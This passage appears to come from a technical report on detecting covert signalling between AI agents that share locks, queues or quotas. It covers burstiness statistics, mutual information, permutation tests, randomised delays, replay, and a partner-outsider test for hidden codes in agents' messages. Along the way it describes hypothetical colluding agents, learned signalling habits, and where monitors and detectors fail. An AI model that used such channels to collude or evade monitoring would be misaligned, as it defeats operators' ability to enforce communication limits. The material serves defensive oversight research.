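Studies of model servers cover far more traffic than studies of agents do, but that traffic mixes agent requests with ordinary chat and other uses. These studies often measure burstiness by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by the average gap. It is 0 for evenly spaced requests and 1 for requests that arrive independently at a constant average rate. A value above 1 means the requests come in clusters.

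*ServeGen* (2025) found values above 1 for several commercial models within a 20-minute period, and the values changed over time. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found the same for most of the models it covered. Many of these also showed positive autocorrelation (busy periods tended to follow busy periods). *FineServe* (2026) found clusters of requests arriving at the same instant, which a standard statistical model of the gaps between requests did not reproduce.

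Bursts in this traffic also occur at many time scales. *DualScale* (2026) examined a week of requests to language models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in windows from a tenth of a second to 10,000 seconds, and found substantial variation at every scale. CC-Hunter's burst detection requires a suitable window length. If agents' use of a lock varied in the same way, the operator could not find a window that hid the innocent bursts and still showed the deliberate ones. But traffic from thousands of users does not reliably predict how two agents use one lock, so the operator would have to check for this variation in the platform's own records.

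### A retry loop that looks like signalling

In a hypothetical example, a retry loop could trigger both the burst ratio and autocorrelation. Agents A and B are not allowed to communicate but share a lock. A is fixing a bug. It runs a test suite that holds the lock for four seconds, spends eight seconds changing the code, and repeats this until it has run the tests 56 times, as in the longest loop in AgentCgroup. The loop takes 672 seconds (about 11 minutes), close to the average length of a GLM run. Meanwhile, one of B's programs tries to take the lock once a second and releases it immediately if it succeeds. It therefore fails four times in every 12 seconds.

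The operator counts B's failures in two-second windows:

| Failures in the window | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of windows | 224 | 0 | 112 |

The dip in the histogram is at one failure, so all 112 windows with two failures belong to the high-density cluster. No other window has any failures, which makes the burst ratio 112 / 112 = 1, the highest possible score.

To compute the autocorrelation, the operator records a 1 for each second in which B failed and a 0 for each second in which it didn't. Shifting this series by 12 seconds lines up every test run with the next one, and the autocorrelation is 660 / 672, or 0.98. At 24 seconds it is still 0.96. Both values are higher than the peak for CC-Hunter's cache channel. By both measures, an agent fixing a bug looks at least as suspicious as a program sending a message.

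The example is unrealistically regular. If the test runs started at irregular times, so that half of them began in the middle of a window, 56 windows would have one failure and 84 would have two. The burst ratio would fall to 84 / 140 = 0.6, still above the threshold of 0.5. The autocorrelation peaks would flatten more, because irregularities add up from one cycle to the next. On the commercial platform that Zheng, Jiang and colleagues studied, the median time between the starts of successive model requests in a tool loop was 8.3 seconds, but a tenth of the intervals were longer than 51 seconds. Retry loops that wait for a language model between attempts are therefore more likely to raise the burst ratio than to produce a clear cycle. Schedules and fixed timers seem more likely to cause false cycles.

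The other tests have innocent triggers too:

| Test | Ordinary behaviour that could cause a false alarm | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Burst ratio | Repeated test runs that hold a lock | How often agents repeat tests, but not which locks the tests hold |
| Autocorrelation | Scheduled tasks, or retries on a fixed timer | How often automated tasks recur |
| Similarity | Retries that have reached a maximum wait, such as 30 seconds | The retry formula, but not how often agents reach its maximum |
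| Corrected conditional entropy | A loop in which each wait is much like the last, giving an unusually low score | How often agents repeat tests, but not the waits that result |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov and entropy | A new kind of task, a new model or a new framework | How much memory and processor use differ between them |

Researchers have measured the behaviour in the last column, but the false alarms are inferred. The mail servers in the CC-Hunter study set off no alarm, which is somewhat reassuring, but they did not repeat one operation dozens of times while another program kept trying to acquire the same lock.

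### Why past runs make a weak baseline

Several of the tests compare new data with a record of innocent behaviour, which is hard to compile for agents. Suppose an operator has seen the 222-second and 259-second runs of the task in AgentCgroup and treats them as normal. The third run takes 402 seconds, 55% longer than the longer of those two. Anything that grows with the length of a run, such as the number of times an agent takes a lock, could then look abnormal. The operator can widen the limits until all three runs pass, but the detector will then miss more signalling.

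Hong argues that percentiles of past use mix up the influences of the framework, the task, and the repeated attempts within a run. A separate baseline for each framework would remove the framework's influence. This should help with peak memory, where the framework explained about half of the variation, but less with processor time, where the framework explained 23% and 69% was explained by neither framework nor task. Nobody has published an equivalent breakdown for lock or queue data.

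Small changes in how agents work together may also alter the load. In one comparison in *MAServeBench* (2026), a writing agent received other agents' drafts instead of their reviewed work. Model calls rose from 25 to 30 because the system revised one section again and did another round of writing and checking. This was a single pair of runs, so the increase may be due to chance, but it would be sensible for an operator to treat a changed workflow as a new workload.

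Run-to-run variation affects some tests more than others. If a run takes twice as long but otherwise proceeds in the same way, its burst ratio stays about the same, because the numbers of high-density and non-empty windows both double. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can also tolerate a longer run, because it compares shares rather than totals. Both tests are affected by variation in the pattern of events, and the three AgentCgroup runs probably differed in that too, since they produced different solutions.

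### Explaining bursts with the tool-call log

The tests so far have used only resource measurements, but an operator can usually also record what each agent was doing. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. By default, both products save a timestamped log of every tool call, including its arguments and output. With such a log, an operator can match a burst to a command and check whether the command explains it.

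The tool's name alone is not enough to judge whether a burst is normal. In AgentCgroup, the peak memory of Bash calls varied by a factor of 13.7, depending on the command. With Haiku, 95% of test runs added no more than 518 megabytes, while Git commands added 13.5 megabytes on average. *CacheWise* (2026) also found, in traces from Claude Code users, that the type of tool and its arguments helped predict how the call would run. Using half a gigabyte for two seconds is normal for a test suite, but a command that only lists changed files warrants investigation if it holds a lock for 30 seconds.

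An investigator may need to explain relatively few calls. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of the tool calls that Zhu and colleagues recorded, but 85% of total tool time. If locks and queues follow the same pattern, explaining the longest calls would account for most of the time in which one agent could have blocked another.

In the earlier lock example, B's failed attempts produced 150 high-density windows and 50 other windows with at least one failure, giving a burst ratio of 0.75. Suppose the log shows that 140 of the high-density windows fell during test runs by A, each of which followed a change to the code. Setting those windows aside leaves the investigator with 10 high-density windows to examine out of 60 windows in total, and lowers the burst ratio to 0.17, well below the threshold.

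In AgentCgroup, 1.5% of memory bursts fell outside tool calls when agents used Haiku, compared with 32.7% when they used GLM. The lower figure may be the better guide for the many commercial agents that, like those using Haiku, call a model on a remote server. Where the model runs on the same machine as the agents, a log of when it was running might explain some of the bursts outside tool calls.

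But a burst during a tool call can still be a signal. Tool calls are also the main way for an agent to use a lock, a quota or a queue, so most deliberate signalling would line up with the log too. The operator therefore needs evidence that the task called for the command. For example, a test run is easy to explain after an edit and harder to explain when it is the tenth identical run with no edit in between, although agents do repeat tests that fail at random. The log is most useful when it includes arguments and file changes as well as start and finish times.

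Logged call times can be misleading. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues compared the logged length of each call with the time the command actually ran. The median difference was 0.13 seconds, but for the slowest 1% of calls it was about ten seconds or more, possibly because the agent was waiting for permission. Bursts of one or two seconds could easily fall in a gap that long. The same check isn't possible for Claude Code because its logs don't give a separate running time.

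Zheng and colleagues built a prototype that would give more exact records. It intercepts each Bash command, runs it in its own control group, and records its duration and peak memory, without changing the agent framework. It would miss commands that don't go through Bash. More than half of the tool calls Hong observed in two of the ten frameworks, Agno and CAMEL, went through the framework's own code and did not appear as a familiar shell command. An operator whose platform runs such frameworks would have to record tool calls in the framework as well.

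Measurements on one framework and two models show that memory bursts match tool calls, but no one has tested whether a covert-channel detector becomes more accurate when it ignores the bursts that tool calls explain. Ignoring them should reduce false alarms, but it could also discard real signals that coincide with plausible work. An operator could measure both effects by also giving normal coding tasks to the signalling test agents described earlier, then counting the false alarms and known signals that remain after removing the explained bursts.

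## Telling a sender and receiver from two agents that compete for a resource

An operator who has used the tool-call log to explain most of agent A's bursts still has to find out whether agent B was reading the rest. That requires a measure of how much the two agents' records depend on each other. The usual one is mutual information, and Ghanem's proposed detector includes estimates of this kind:

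I(A; B) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log₂ [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of time windows in which A's record has the value *a* and B's has the value *b*, while *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*) are the shares for each agent separately. If the records are independent, *p*(*a*, *b*) equals *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*), so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero. Two agents that only compete for a resource can also have high mutual information, so a high value alone does not show that they are signalling.

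### A lock that carries 0.53 bits

Suppose A holds a lock in half of all ten-second windows. B has to wait in 90% of the windows in which A holds the lock, and in 10% of the others because a third agent sometimes holds it.

| | B waits | B does not wait |
|---|---|---|
| A holds the lock | 45% | 5% |
| A does not hold the lock | 5% | 45% |

If the two records were independent, each cell would contain 25% of the windows. The mutual information is therefore

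2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) = 0.53 bits per window.

Yet the agents in this example are only contending for the lock, and neither is sending anything. A holds the lock because its tests need it, and B waits for A to release it.

The figure is the same as for the noisy channel described earlier, which got one reading in ten wrong. If A held or released the lock according to the bits of an encrypted message, the table would look the same, and B could learn up to 0.53 bits per window. Mutual information measures how much the channel could carry when A uses the lock this way, not whether anyone used it to send a message. In *Putting Trojans on the Horns of a Dilemma*, Crandall, Brevik and colleagues trace several old problems in information-flow security to this property of information, which measures everything that could have happened rather than what did happen.

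Mutual information is also symmetric, so it can't identify the sender, which the logs often leave ambiguous as well.

Fang, Dayapule and colleagues describe a similar detector for processors in *A Noise-resilient Detection Method against Advanced Cache Timing Channel Attack*. It compares how often the receiver misses data in one section of the cache when the sender has just used that section and when it has not. For the lock, the equivalent difference is 90% minus 10%, or 80 percentage points. In a simulation where sender and receiver took turns, the receiver's miss rate in the sections that carried the message fell by 100% when the sender had been inactive. The rate fell by at most 50% in sections where the receiver caused its own misses. When sender and receiver ran at the same time, the drop in the sender's section was 60%.

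The method seems good at finding where one process affects another. But Fang and colleagues point out that the sender in a covert channel behaves much like the unwitting victim of a side channel. They did not test ordinary programs. They rely on the CC-Hunter study for the claim that such programs do not affect each other in this way, but programs that share a lock do so by design.

### Two conditions for use

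To show that the agents used the channel, an investigator needs evidence for two further conditions:

1. A's work does not explain A's pattern of using the resource.
2. B's later actions depend on that pattern, beyond the effects of the delay itself.

The first condition is about the sender. In the lock example, A's tests explain the pattern, so the condition fails despite the 0.53 bits.

Delays ordinarily make an agent finish later, try again, or run out of time. A receiver also acts differently depending on where the delays fell. For example, it might open one file after the sequence "wait, wait, no wait" and another after "no wait, wait, wait", although the total delay is the same.

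To test whether B is decoding a message from A, the operator should compare what B does after different sequences of waits, and subtract the effect of the same sequences on an agent that has no message to read. Holding B's waits fixed in the statistics would be a mistake, because B learns about A through the lock only from those waits. Once the analysis takes them as given, A's pattern adds no information about B's later actions, even if B is decoding a message.

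Neither condition is enough alone. The agents in Lin's early system that failed to release a lock were holding it for reasons unrelated to their work, but nobody was reading anything from it. When one of Carlini's agents found a task locked, it chose a different task, so its actions depended on the lock, but the other agent's work explained why the lock was taken. A real message can also fail the second condition, because B may store what it receives and use it after the records end. The lack of a reaction from B is therefore only weak evidence that no message was sent.

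B's attempts to read the resource can also be evidence. In *Understanding Contention-Based Channels and Using Them for Defense*, Hunger, Kazdagli and colleagues show that a receiver in a hardware contention channel has to disturb the resource to read it, which overwrites the bit. A network receiver, by contrast, can measure the gaps between packets without affecting them. Locks are closer to the hardware case, because B usually has to try to take a lock to find out whether it is free. Repeated attempts by B to take a lock that its task doesn't require are therefore suspicious, whatever B does next. This argument does not cover a receiver that only queries a balance or a lock's status. Hunger and colleagues likewise exclude channels in which the receiver directly reads a state that the sender left behind.

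### Three hard cases

The following cases are hypothetical, but the first two resemble ordinary arrangements on agent platforms.

In the first, A and B both start every ten minutes. A runs a test suite that holds the lock for 40 seconds. B waits for the lock and then writes a report. B's reports follow A's use of the lock all day, which looks like a reaction, but the schedule and the tests explain what A does, and B would have written its reports whatever A had done. Both conditions therefore correctly fail. The operator needs a copy of the schedule to determine this, and a platform may not keep old schedules alongside its resource telemetry.

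In the second case, A and B are copies of one model with similar tasks. Such copies may act alike without communicating, so B's later actions may resemble A's regardless of what happens at the lock. To test the first condition, the operator can run more copies of the model on A's task, on a platform with no other agents. If they use the lock as A did, A's pattern does not depend on having a receiver.

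Even if A's lock pattern stays the same without B, the pair may still be using a covert channel. Copies of a model may share a signaling convention that nobody gave them, and A may follow it whether or not B is there. To test for this, the operator would also have to give some copies the same work but different confidential data. If the lock pattern changes with the data, the work does not explain the change.

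In the third case, the agents learn a habit of yielding. Suppose a developer trains agents together on one platform and rewards the group for finishing quickly. After training, A tends to take and release the lock twice in quick succession before a long build, and B tends to switch to other work when this happens. Nobody planned this, and no instruction mentions it. The build doesn't need the two short holds, so the first condition is met. Two short delays would not normally make an agent change its plans, so the second is met too.

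The habit therefore meets the conditions for use of the channel. That seems right in terms of information, because B's behaviour shows that it received advance notice of the build. But signalling is defined here as deliberate, and resource records cannot establish whether a trained habit is deliberate. For an operator who has forbidden the two agents to communicate, it is probably more useful to ask what the habit conveys. B learns only about A's workload if the short holds always mean that a long build is coming, but the leak is much more serious if they vary with the contents of a confidential file, even if it arose in the same way.

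The case is simpler if training has taught B just to give way whenever the lock is busy, and A takes the lock only when its work requires it. The first condition then fails, and the operator can treat the pattern as contention.

### Conditioning on load and tool calls

Two agents' records can be statistically dependent because both depend on something else. Suppose a third agent's builds keep a job queue busy half the time. Agents A and B each wait in 90% of windows when the queue is busy and 10% when it is quiet, independently of each other in either case. Over the day, the two agents are in the same state (both waiting or both not) in 82% of windows, and their mutual information is 0.32 bits, although neither affects the other.

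The remedy is to calculate the mutual information separately for each level of load and take the weighted average:

I(A; B | Z) = Σ *p*(*z*) I(A; B | Z = *z*)

Here Z is the load. A's waits are independent of B's within both the busy windows and the quiet ones, so this conditional mutual information is zero.

The load in this calculation must come from other agents. The machine's total load, though easier to use, includes A and B, so conditioning on it can create dependence where there was none. Suppose A and B each keep one processor busy in half of all windows, independently, and nothing else runs. Exactly one processor is busy in half the windows, and in those windows, if A is busy, B must be idle, and vice versa. Conditioning on the total therefore produces 0.5 bits of mutual information between independent agents.

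Conditioning on A's tool calls seems even more useful, because they are closer to A's reasons. If A holds the lock during every test run and at no other time, the 0.53 bits in the lock example drop to zero once the operator conditions on the type of call. But they would also drop to zero if A had run the tests to send a message, because the tool call would then be part of the signal.

It is safer to condition on things that A did not choose, such as its instructions, the schedule, and the results of its earlier commands. A rule such as "a test run is expected after an edit" is less safe because A also chooses its edits. The rule still gives some protection, because to make an unnecessary test run look expected, A would have to make an unnecessary edit, which an investigator can examine.

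Short records limit how much the operator can condition on. An eight-minute task has 48 ten-second windows. Splitting them by ten types of tool call and three levels of load gives 30 groups, with fewer than two windows in each on average. Combining tasks puts more windows in each group, but agents' runs vary a lot.

### Permutation tests

Estimates of mutual information from short records also tend to be too high. With 48 windows and two equally common states per agent, two independent agents will score about 0.015 bits on average, and the bias grows with the number of states. A permutation test shows whether a score is higher than chance would produce:

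1. Calculate the mutual information between A's series and B's.
2. Shuffle B's windows into a random order and calculate it again.
3. Repeat the shuffle, say, 999 times.
4. Count how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000.

The result is a *p*-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the pairing of windows were random. With 999 shuffles, it can't be smaller than 0.001.

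Shuffling single windows is wrong for bursty data. If A and B each have a few long bursts, shuffling scatters B's bursts across the day, and the real series can stand out from the shuffled ones just because it is less scattered. Instead, the operator can shift B's whole series by a random amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning, which keeps nearly all of B's bursts intact. But a record of 48 windows allows only 47 shifts, so the smallest *p*-value is 1/48, or about 0.02.

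Which explanation the test can rule out depends on what the operator shuffles. To check for a shared schedule, the operator can pair A's records from one day with B's records from the same times on other days. If the dependence is just as strong, the schedule explains it.

In the lock example, all of these tests would probably give a significant result, because A does delay B. A permutation test for signalling has to address the second condition. The operator could take sessions in which B waited about the same total time and shuffle the pairing between A's patterns and B's later actions. If the association is stronger in the real pairing than in nearly all the shuffled ones, either the order of the waits affects B's later actions or something the operator has not measured affects both agents.

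A high *p*-value does not rule out an effect, especially in a small sample. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a permutation test to check whether two providers of the same language model gave different replies in an experiment with trading agents. The *p*-value was 0.60, but one provider had served only 42 of the simulated hours, so the test could rule out only large differences.

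### Random delays added by the platform

Unmeasured common causes are a problem for any method that relies only on observation. The platform can avoid this problem by using a random number generator to choose which of B's lock requests to delay. If B then behaves differently after the delayed requests, a schedule, shared model or third agent can't explain the difference.

Suppose B asks for the lock 200 times, and the platform adds ten seconds to a random half of the requests. B abandons its current task after 30% of the delayed requests and 10% of the others. The delay raises the rate by about 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 31.

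An innocent agent may also abandon a task when a lock is slow. The operator therefore has to give the same delays to a comparison agent that has B's role but no connection to A. If the comparison agent abandons its task just as often, B's reaction is ordinary.

The platform can also randomly delay some of A's requests, which changes when A holds the lock. If B's later actions shift too, they depend on what A does. If they stay at the same time of day, B is more likely to be following a schedule.

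These experiments slow B down, since a hundred ten-second delays add nearly 17 minutes of waiting. The delays should be of lengths that B encounters in ordinary work, or the test will measure its reaction to an unusual event. The platform also has to log each delay it adds, so that an investigator doesn't later attribute it to A. A real receiver may not react to the delays, because a random delay probably garbles a message instead of forming a meaningful one. A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one. No published experiment seems to have used random delays to identify a receiver on an agent platform, so their value here is inferred from how randomised experiments work in general.

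Delaying requests also does little to test the first condition. To test it, the operator needs to find out how A would have used the resource if it had nothing to send.

### Replay against expected timing

One way to tell a sender and receiver from two competing agents is to run the same program again and compare the timing. This is difficult even for ordinary software, because run times vary. Chen, Moore and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels with Time-Deterministic Replay*, timed a simple program that sets four megabytes of memory to zero. On an ordinary machine with its usual background activity, the slowest run took nearly three times as long as the fastest. Interrupts, other programs and the contents of the cache all affected the time.

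Earlier replay systems recorded a program's inputs and supplied them again at the same points in its execution, which reproduced its outputs but not its timing. Chen and colleagues built Sanity, a system that also reproduces the timing. It runs Java programs, clears the caches before starting, uses the same areas of physical memory for the recording and the replay, and handles interrupts on a separate processor core. In 100 one-minute recordings of a file server, 97% of the replays had running times within 1% of the original, and the largest difference was 1.85%.

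To detect a covert channel, an auditor replays the recorded inputs on another machine of the same type, using a known-clean copy of the server software. Any response whose timing differs noticeably between the original run and the replay is suspect. Chen and colleagues tested this on four channels and scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a covert sample above an innocent one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

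Replay scored 1 on all four channels. Corrected conditional entropy scored between 0.89 and 1 on three of them. The fourth channel sent only one bit every 100 packets, as a sender leaking a short password might. Corrected conditional entropy scored 0.64 on it, and the best statistical test scored only 0.81. Replay doesn't need to identify a pattern, so it can in principle detect a single delayed packet.

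These results are much better than those of any of the statistical tests, but they depend on conditions that agent platforms don't meet. Sanity ran one virtual machine on each computer. Chen and colleagues expect that other virtual machines would disturb the timing through shared hardware such as the memory bus, and such interference is normal on an agent platform. The researchers also had a clean copy of the software, but if an agent's model has learned to signal, a second copy given the same inputs is likely to signal too, and the replay will match the original.

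*ReplayConfusion* (Yan, Shalabi and Torrellas, 2016) also uses record and replay, to detect covert channels in caches. Fang and colleagues class it among methods that look for the repetitive pattern a sender and receiver leave. Agents' retry loops and scheduled tasks are repetitive too, so a version for agent platforms would need a new test for false alarms.

The replay can change the secret instead of the software, which avoids the need for a clean copy. Crandall and colleagues recorded a Linux system while a program handled a secret of ten random letters, then replayed the recording many times with different secrets and compared what ended up on the hard disk:

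- When nothing leaked, ten replays with ten secrets all gave the same result.
- When just under two bits leaked, 38 replays gave four different results. That was enough to conclude with 99.8% confidence that the leak was within a limit of two bits, assuming that the possible results were equally likely.
- When just under three bits leaked, a fifth result appeared after only five replays, which showed that the leak had probably exceeded the limit.

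On an agent platform, an operator could test the first condition directly by replacing the confidential file that A read with others of similar length and difficulty, and comparing how A uses the lock. This comparison works only if the files require the same amount of work, because a file with more errors will lead to more test runs.

Crandall and colleagues leave covert channels to later work, but they describe a difficulty that would matter here. A replay copies some events from the log, including their timing. If the secret influenced one of those events in the original run, the replay repeats that event unchanged for every other secret, which hides the leak.

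### Replaying agents whose runs differ

Replay is even harder with agents, because a language model given the same prompt may choose a different action. According to Chen and colleagues, an earlier detector sent the same traffic to two virtual machines and compared their timing, but without determinism the machines would soon diverge and cause many false alarms. Two runs of an agent would presumably diverge faster.

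An operator can replay a run without the model by executing its logged tool calls in a fresh container and measuring how long each command holds the lock. If a test suite held the lock for 40 seconds in the original run but only four in the replay, the investigator has to account for the extra 36 seconds, which may be due to load from other agents. This kind of replay can show that a command took longer than it should have, but not that A chose the command in order to signal, because the choice comes from the log. Crandall and colleagues describe this difficulty.

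The operator can instead replay the model one step at a time, giving it the exact prompt the agent received at some step, generating several new replies, and comparing them with what the agent did. Denamganaï did this with trading agents and found that the logged action was the most frequent reply in 84% of turns in one set of markets and 92% in another. Those agents had only four possible actions, so agreement would probably be lower for coding agents, which can write any command.

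A whole run may not be repeatable even if its individual steps usually are. If each step independently matched 92% of the time, all the steps in a 30-step run would match only about 8% of the time (0.92³⁰). Replay therefore seems workable for agents if it compares the distribution of many replies at individual steps, but not if it requires complete runs to match exactly.

Step-by-step replay suits the second condition particularly well because the operator can change one thing in B's prompt and leave the rest alone. In *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay*, Shafique, Po and Goel apply a similar idea to break-ins that span several login sessions. They test whether one session really depends on another by replaying it with and without the suspect input and comparing the outputs. The test is needed because sessions that use a common object, such as a password file, appear to depend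 on one another even when they don't.

### Comparing the partner with an outsider

In October 2026, Denamganaï published a test of this kind for hidden codes in agents' messages, called Partner-Outsider Positive Listening (PoPLi). If a message contains a private code, the intended partner should react to its exact wording, while an uninvolved agent in the same position should react only to its meaning.

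The experiment used a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all run by one language model. Each seller could send the other sellers a message every hour. In the markets with a code, seller B had private instructions that a message from seller A beginning with S meant "hold your price" and one beginning with L meant "lower it". A's messages were scripted short remarks about the market, and their first letters followed a random schedule.

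The test replays B's logged prompt with A's message intact, then with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes the first letter. It sorts B's replies into four actions: lower the price, hold it, raise it or withdraw. The change in B's behaviour is the total variation distance between the two sets of replies:

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|

If B holds its price in all five replies to the original, but holds it in only one of five replies to the paraphrase and lowers it in the other four, the distance is ½ (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. Denamganaï subtracts the distance expected from random variation, then repeats the procedure with an outsider, a fresh copy of B's model that has B's role and the public history but not B's private instructions, memory or notes. The PoPLi score is B's corrected distance minus the outsider's.

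| Relationship between A and B | PoPLi score | Markets flagged by a monitor reading all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, intention stated openly | −0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward and hidden code | 0.59 | 6 of 10 |
| Hidden code, stated intention agrees with it | 0.48 | 9 of 10 |
| Hidden code, stated intention contradicts it | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

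The last two rows describe different hours of the same ten markets. The 95% intervals for all three scores with a code lie above 0.29, and the intervals for the three scores without a code include or end at zero. The monitor, another language model, did worse. It flagged nearly every market without collusion, because the unscripted sellers talked openly about minimum prices. When it read only A's messages, it flagged none of the 50 markets.

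The comparison with an outsider addresses the same problem as the lock example. Both agents may respond to a message, just as any agent may respond to a delay, so only a difference between their responses points to a private code. PoPLi therefore tests the second condition. It provides no evidence about the first, since the script determined A's messages.

The experiment covers one market, one model and one simple code that B was instructed to follow. The test also can't detect a code carried by a message's meaning, because the paraphrase preserves that meaning. It is also harder to apply to copies of one model. If the model learned the convention in training, an outsider based on the same model knows it too, which lowers the score. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider based on a different model. If the score is higher with that outsider, the convention probably comes from the shared model.

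*Colosseum* and *Audit the Whisper*, two other proposals for auditing collusion, also examine agents' messages or behaviour rather than resource telemetry. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) considers collusion between agents severely under-studied, so there may be little other work to draw on.

PoPLi could perhaps be adapted to a shared lock. Reordering B's waits without changing their total would take the place of paraphrasing. An innocent agent loses 50 seconds to five ten-second waits in any order, but a receiver reading one bit per window would get a different message if the order changed. If reordering the waits changes B's next action but not the outsider's, B is reacting to the order. This version would miss a message carried by the total.

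An operator could replay such a change only if the waits appear in B's prompt. A language model can tell how long a tool call took only if its input shows the delay, for example through a timestamp, an error message or the output of a program that measured the time. The platform should therefore keep B's prompts along with the resource records. If nothing in the prompts reflects the waits, the model cannot have read a message from the lock, although a program it started could have.

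## Error rates and the limits of detection

The earlier example with 16 agents produced about six false alarms and at most one real one. A larger platform has many more pairs of agents and would have to test them throughout the day.

### Base rates on a platform with 1,000 agents

A platform with 1,000 agents has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Suppose that exactly one pair signals, and does so all day. A detector with a true-positive rate (TPR) of 95% and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% checks every pair in each 51.2-second window, the observation period in CC-Hunter. Each window produces about 500 false alarms and at most one real one. Over a day's 1,687.5 windows, the operator receives about 843,000 false alarms and 1,600 real ones, so only about 0.2% of the alarms are real.

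The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

P(signalling | alarm) = π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR]

The base rate π, the share of pairs that are signalling, is 1 in 499,500. Because π is so small, the false-positive rate matters much more than the true-positive rate. A perfect true-positive rate would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.19% to 0.20%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 526,000.

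People tend to overlook how common an event is when they judge a test for it, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer installation with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of all alarms would be real, and Axelsson expects that people would stop caring about them. Several detectors in the studies he compared had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

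The single signalling pair here is an assumption, as was Axelsson's number of intrusions. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents signal covertly, and if none do, every alarm is false.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, concludes that the base-rate fallacy remains in effect. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a malicious-command detector that produced many more false positives than its developers expected, which they traced to the base rate. They would rather have analysts sift through false alarms than risk missing real attacks. That may be sensible for a few hundred alarms a day, but at one minute per alarm, 843,000 alarms would occupy about 1,750 people working eight-hour shifts.

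### Fewer pairs, longer windows and stricter thresholds

Testing fewer pairs is the easiest improvement. Suppose the platform puts 20 agents on each of 50 machines, and agents share resources only with others on the same machine. Then only 50 × 190 = 9,500 pairs share a resource they could use to signal. False alarms fall to about 9.5 per window, and 9% of all alarms are real. If the operator forbids communication in only a tenth of those pairs, 950 are left to test, and about half of the alarms are real.

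Excluding some pairs of agents from testing doesn't lower the true-positive rate for the remaining pairs, but the detector will miss any signalling within the excluded ones. An operator who forgot that all 1,000 agents share one quota for language-model requests would leave 490,000 pairs unmonitored.

Longer windows reduce the number of decisions. With one-hour windows and the same error rates, the detector would make 24 decisions a day about each pair, and the original 499,500 pairs would produce about 12,000 false alarms a day. Only 0.2% of the alarms would be real, as before. More importantly, an hour contains 70 times as much data as 51.2 seconds, which may allow a lower false-positive rate without more misses.

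A long window delays detection and dilutes the covert signal with ordinary activity. The 64-bit key in Gligor's example leaks in less than 11 minutes. A one-hour window might not close until 49 minutes after the leak ended, and the signalling would fill only 18% of it. Cabuk and colleagues' similarity test missed most covert samples when half of each sample was ordinary traffic.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more signalling. To see how much, suppose scores for innocent pairs follow a bell curve, and scores for signalling pairs follow the same curve shifted upwards just enough to give the original error rates. The detector again checks all 499,500 pairs every 51.2 seconds.

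| False-positive rate | True-positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 843,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 84,300 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 68% | 8,430 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49% | 843 | 50% |

At the strictest threshold, half of the alarms are real, but the detector misses half of the windows in which the pair is signalling. The trade-off is probably worse in practice, because bursty load is likely to produce extreme scores more often than a bell curve would, and the operator would have to raise the threshold further to get the same reduction in false alarms.

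Very low false-positive rates are also hard to verify. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* independent trials, the operator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million such trials on innocent pairs. The CC-Hunter study had 128 pairs. A platform with 499,500 pairs produces three million results in about five minutes, but these are far from independent because they all come from the same 1,000 agents.

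### Counting alarms by pair

The operator can also count each pair's alarms over a day. With the original error rates, an innocent pair would set off 1.7 on average, and the signalling pair about 1,600. Even if the pair signalled for only 11 minutes, it would set off about 12. On average, only 0.1 innocent pairs would reach that number, so the signalling pair would probably still have the most alarms.

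This works only if false alarms are independent from one window to the next, which seems unlikely for agents. Zheng and colleagues found test-retry loops in most of their runs, and a pair in a long loop could set off the same alarm in every window. In the worst case, the same 500 innocent pairs would produce all the false alarms, and each would have as many alarms as the signalling pair. The operator therefore needs to measure how false alarms cluster as well as how common they are.

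### An upper bound for every detector

A detector that flags pairs at random, without using their records, has equal true-positive and false-positive rates. The margin between the two rates shows how much the records help. However good the detector is, this margin can't exceed a limit that depends on how different signalling records are from innocent ones:

1. Let P be the probability distribution of the records that innocent pairs produce, and Q the distribution for signalling pairs. A detector flags some set R of possible records. Its false-positive rate is P(R), and its true-positive rate is Q(R).
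2. The margin is Q(R) − P(R). It is largest when R contains exactly those records that are more probable under Q than under P. This maximum is the total variation distance between P and Q, the same measure that Denamganaï used to compare agents' replies.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that the total variation distance is at most √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy between P and Q.
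4. Therefore TPR ≤ FPR + √(D/2).

The relative entropy is

D(P‖Q) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)].

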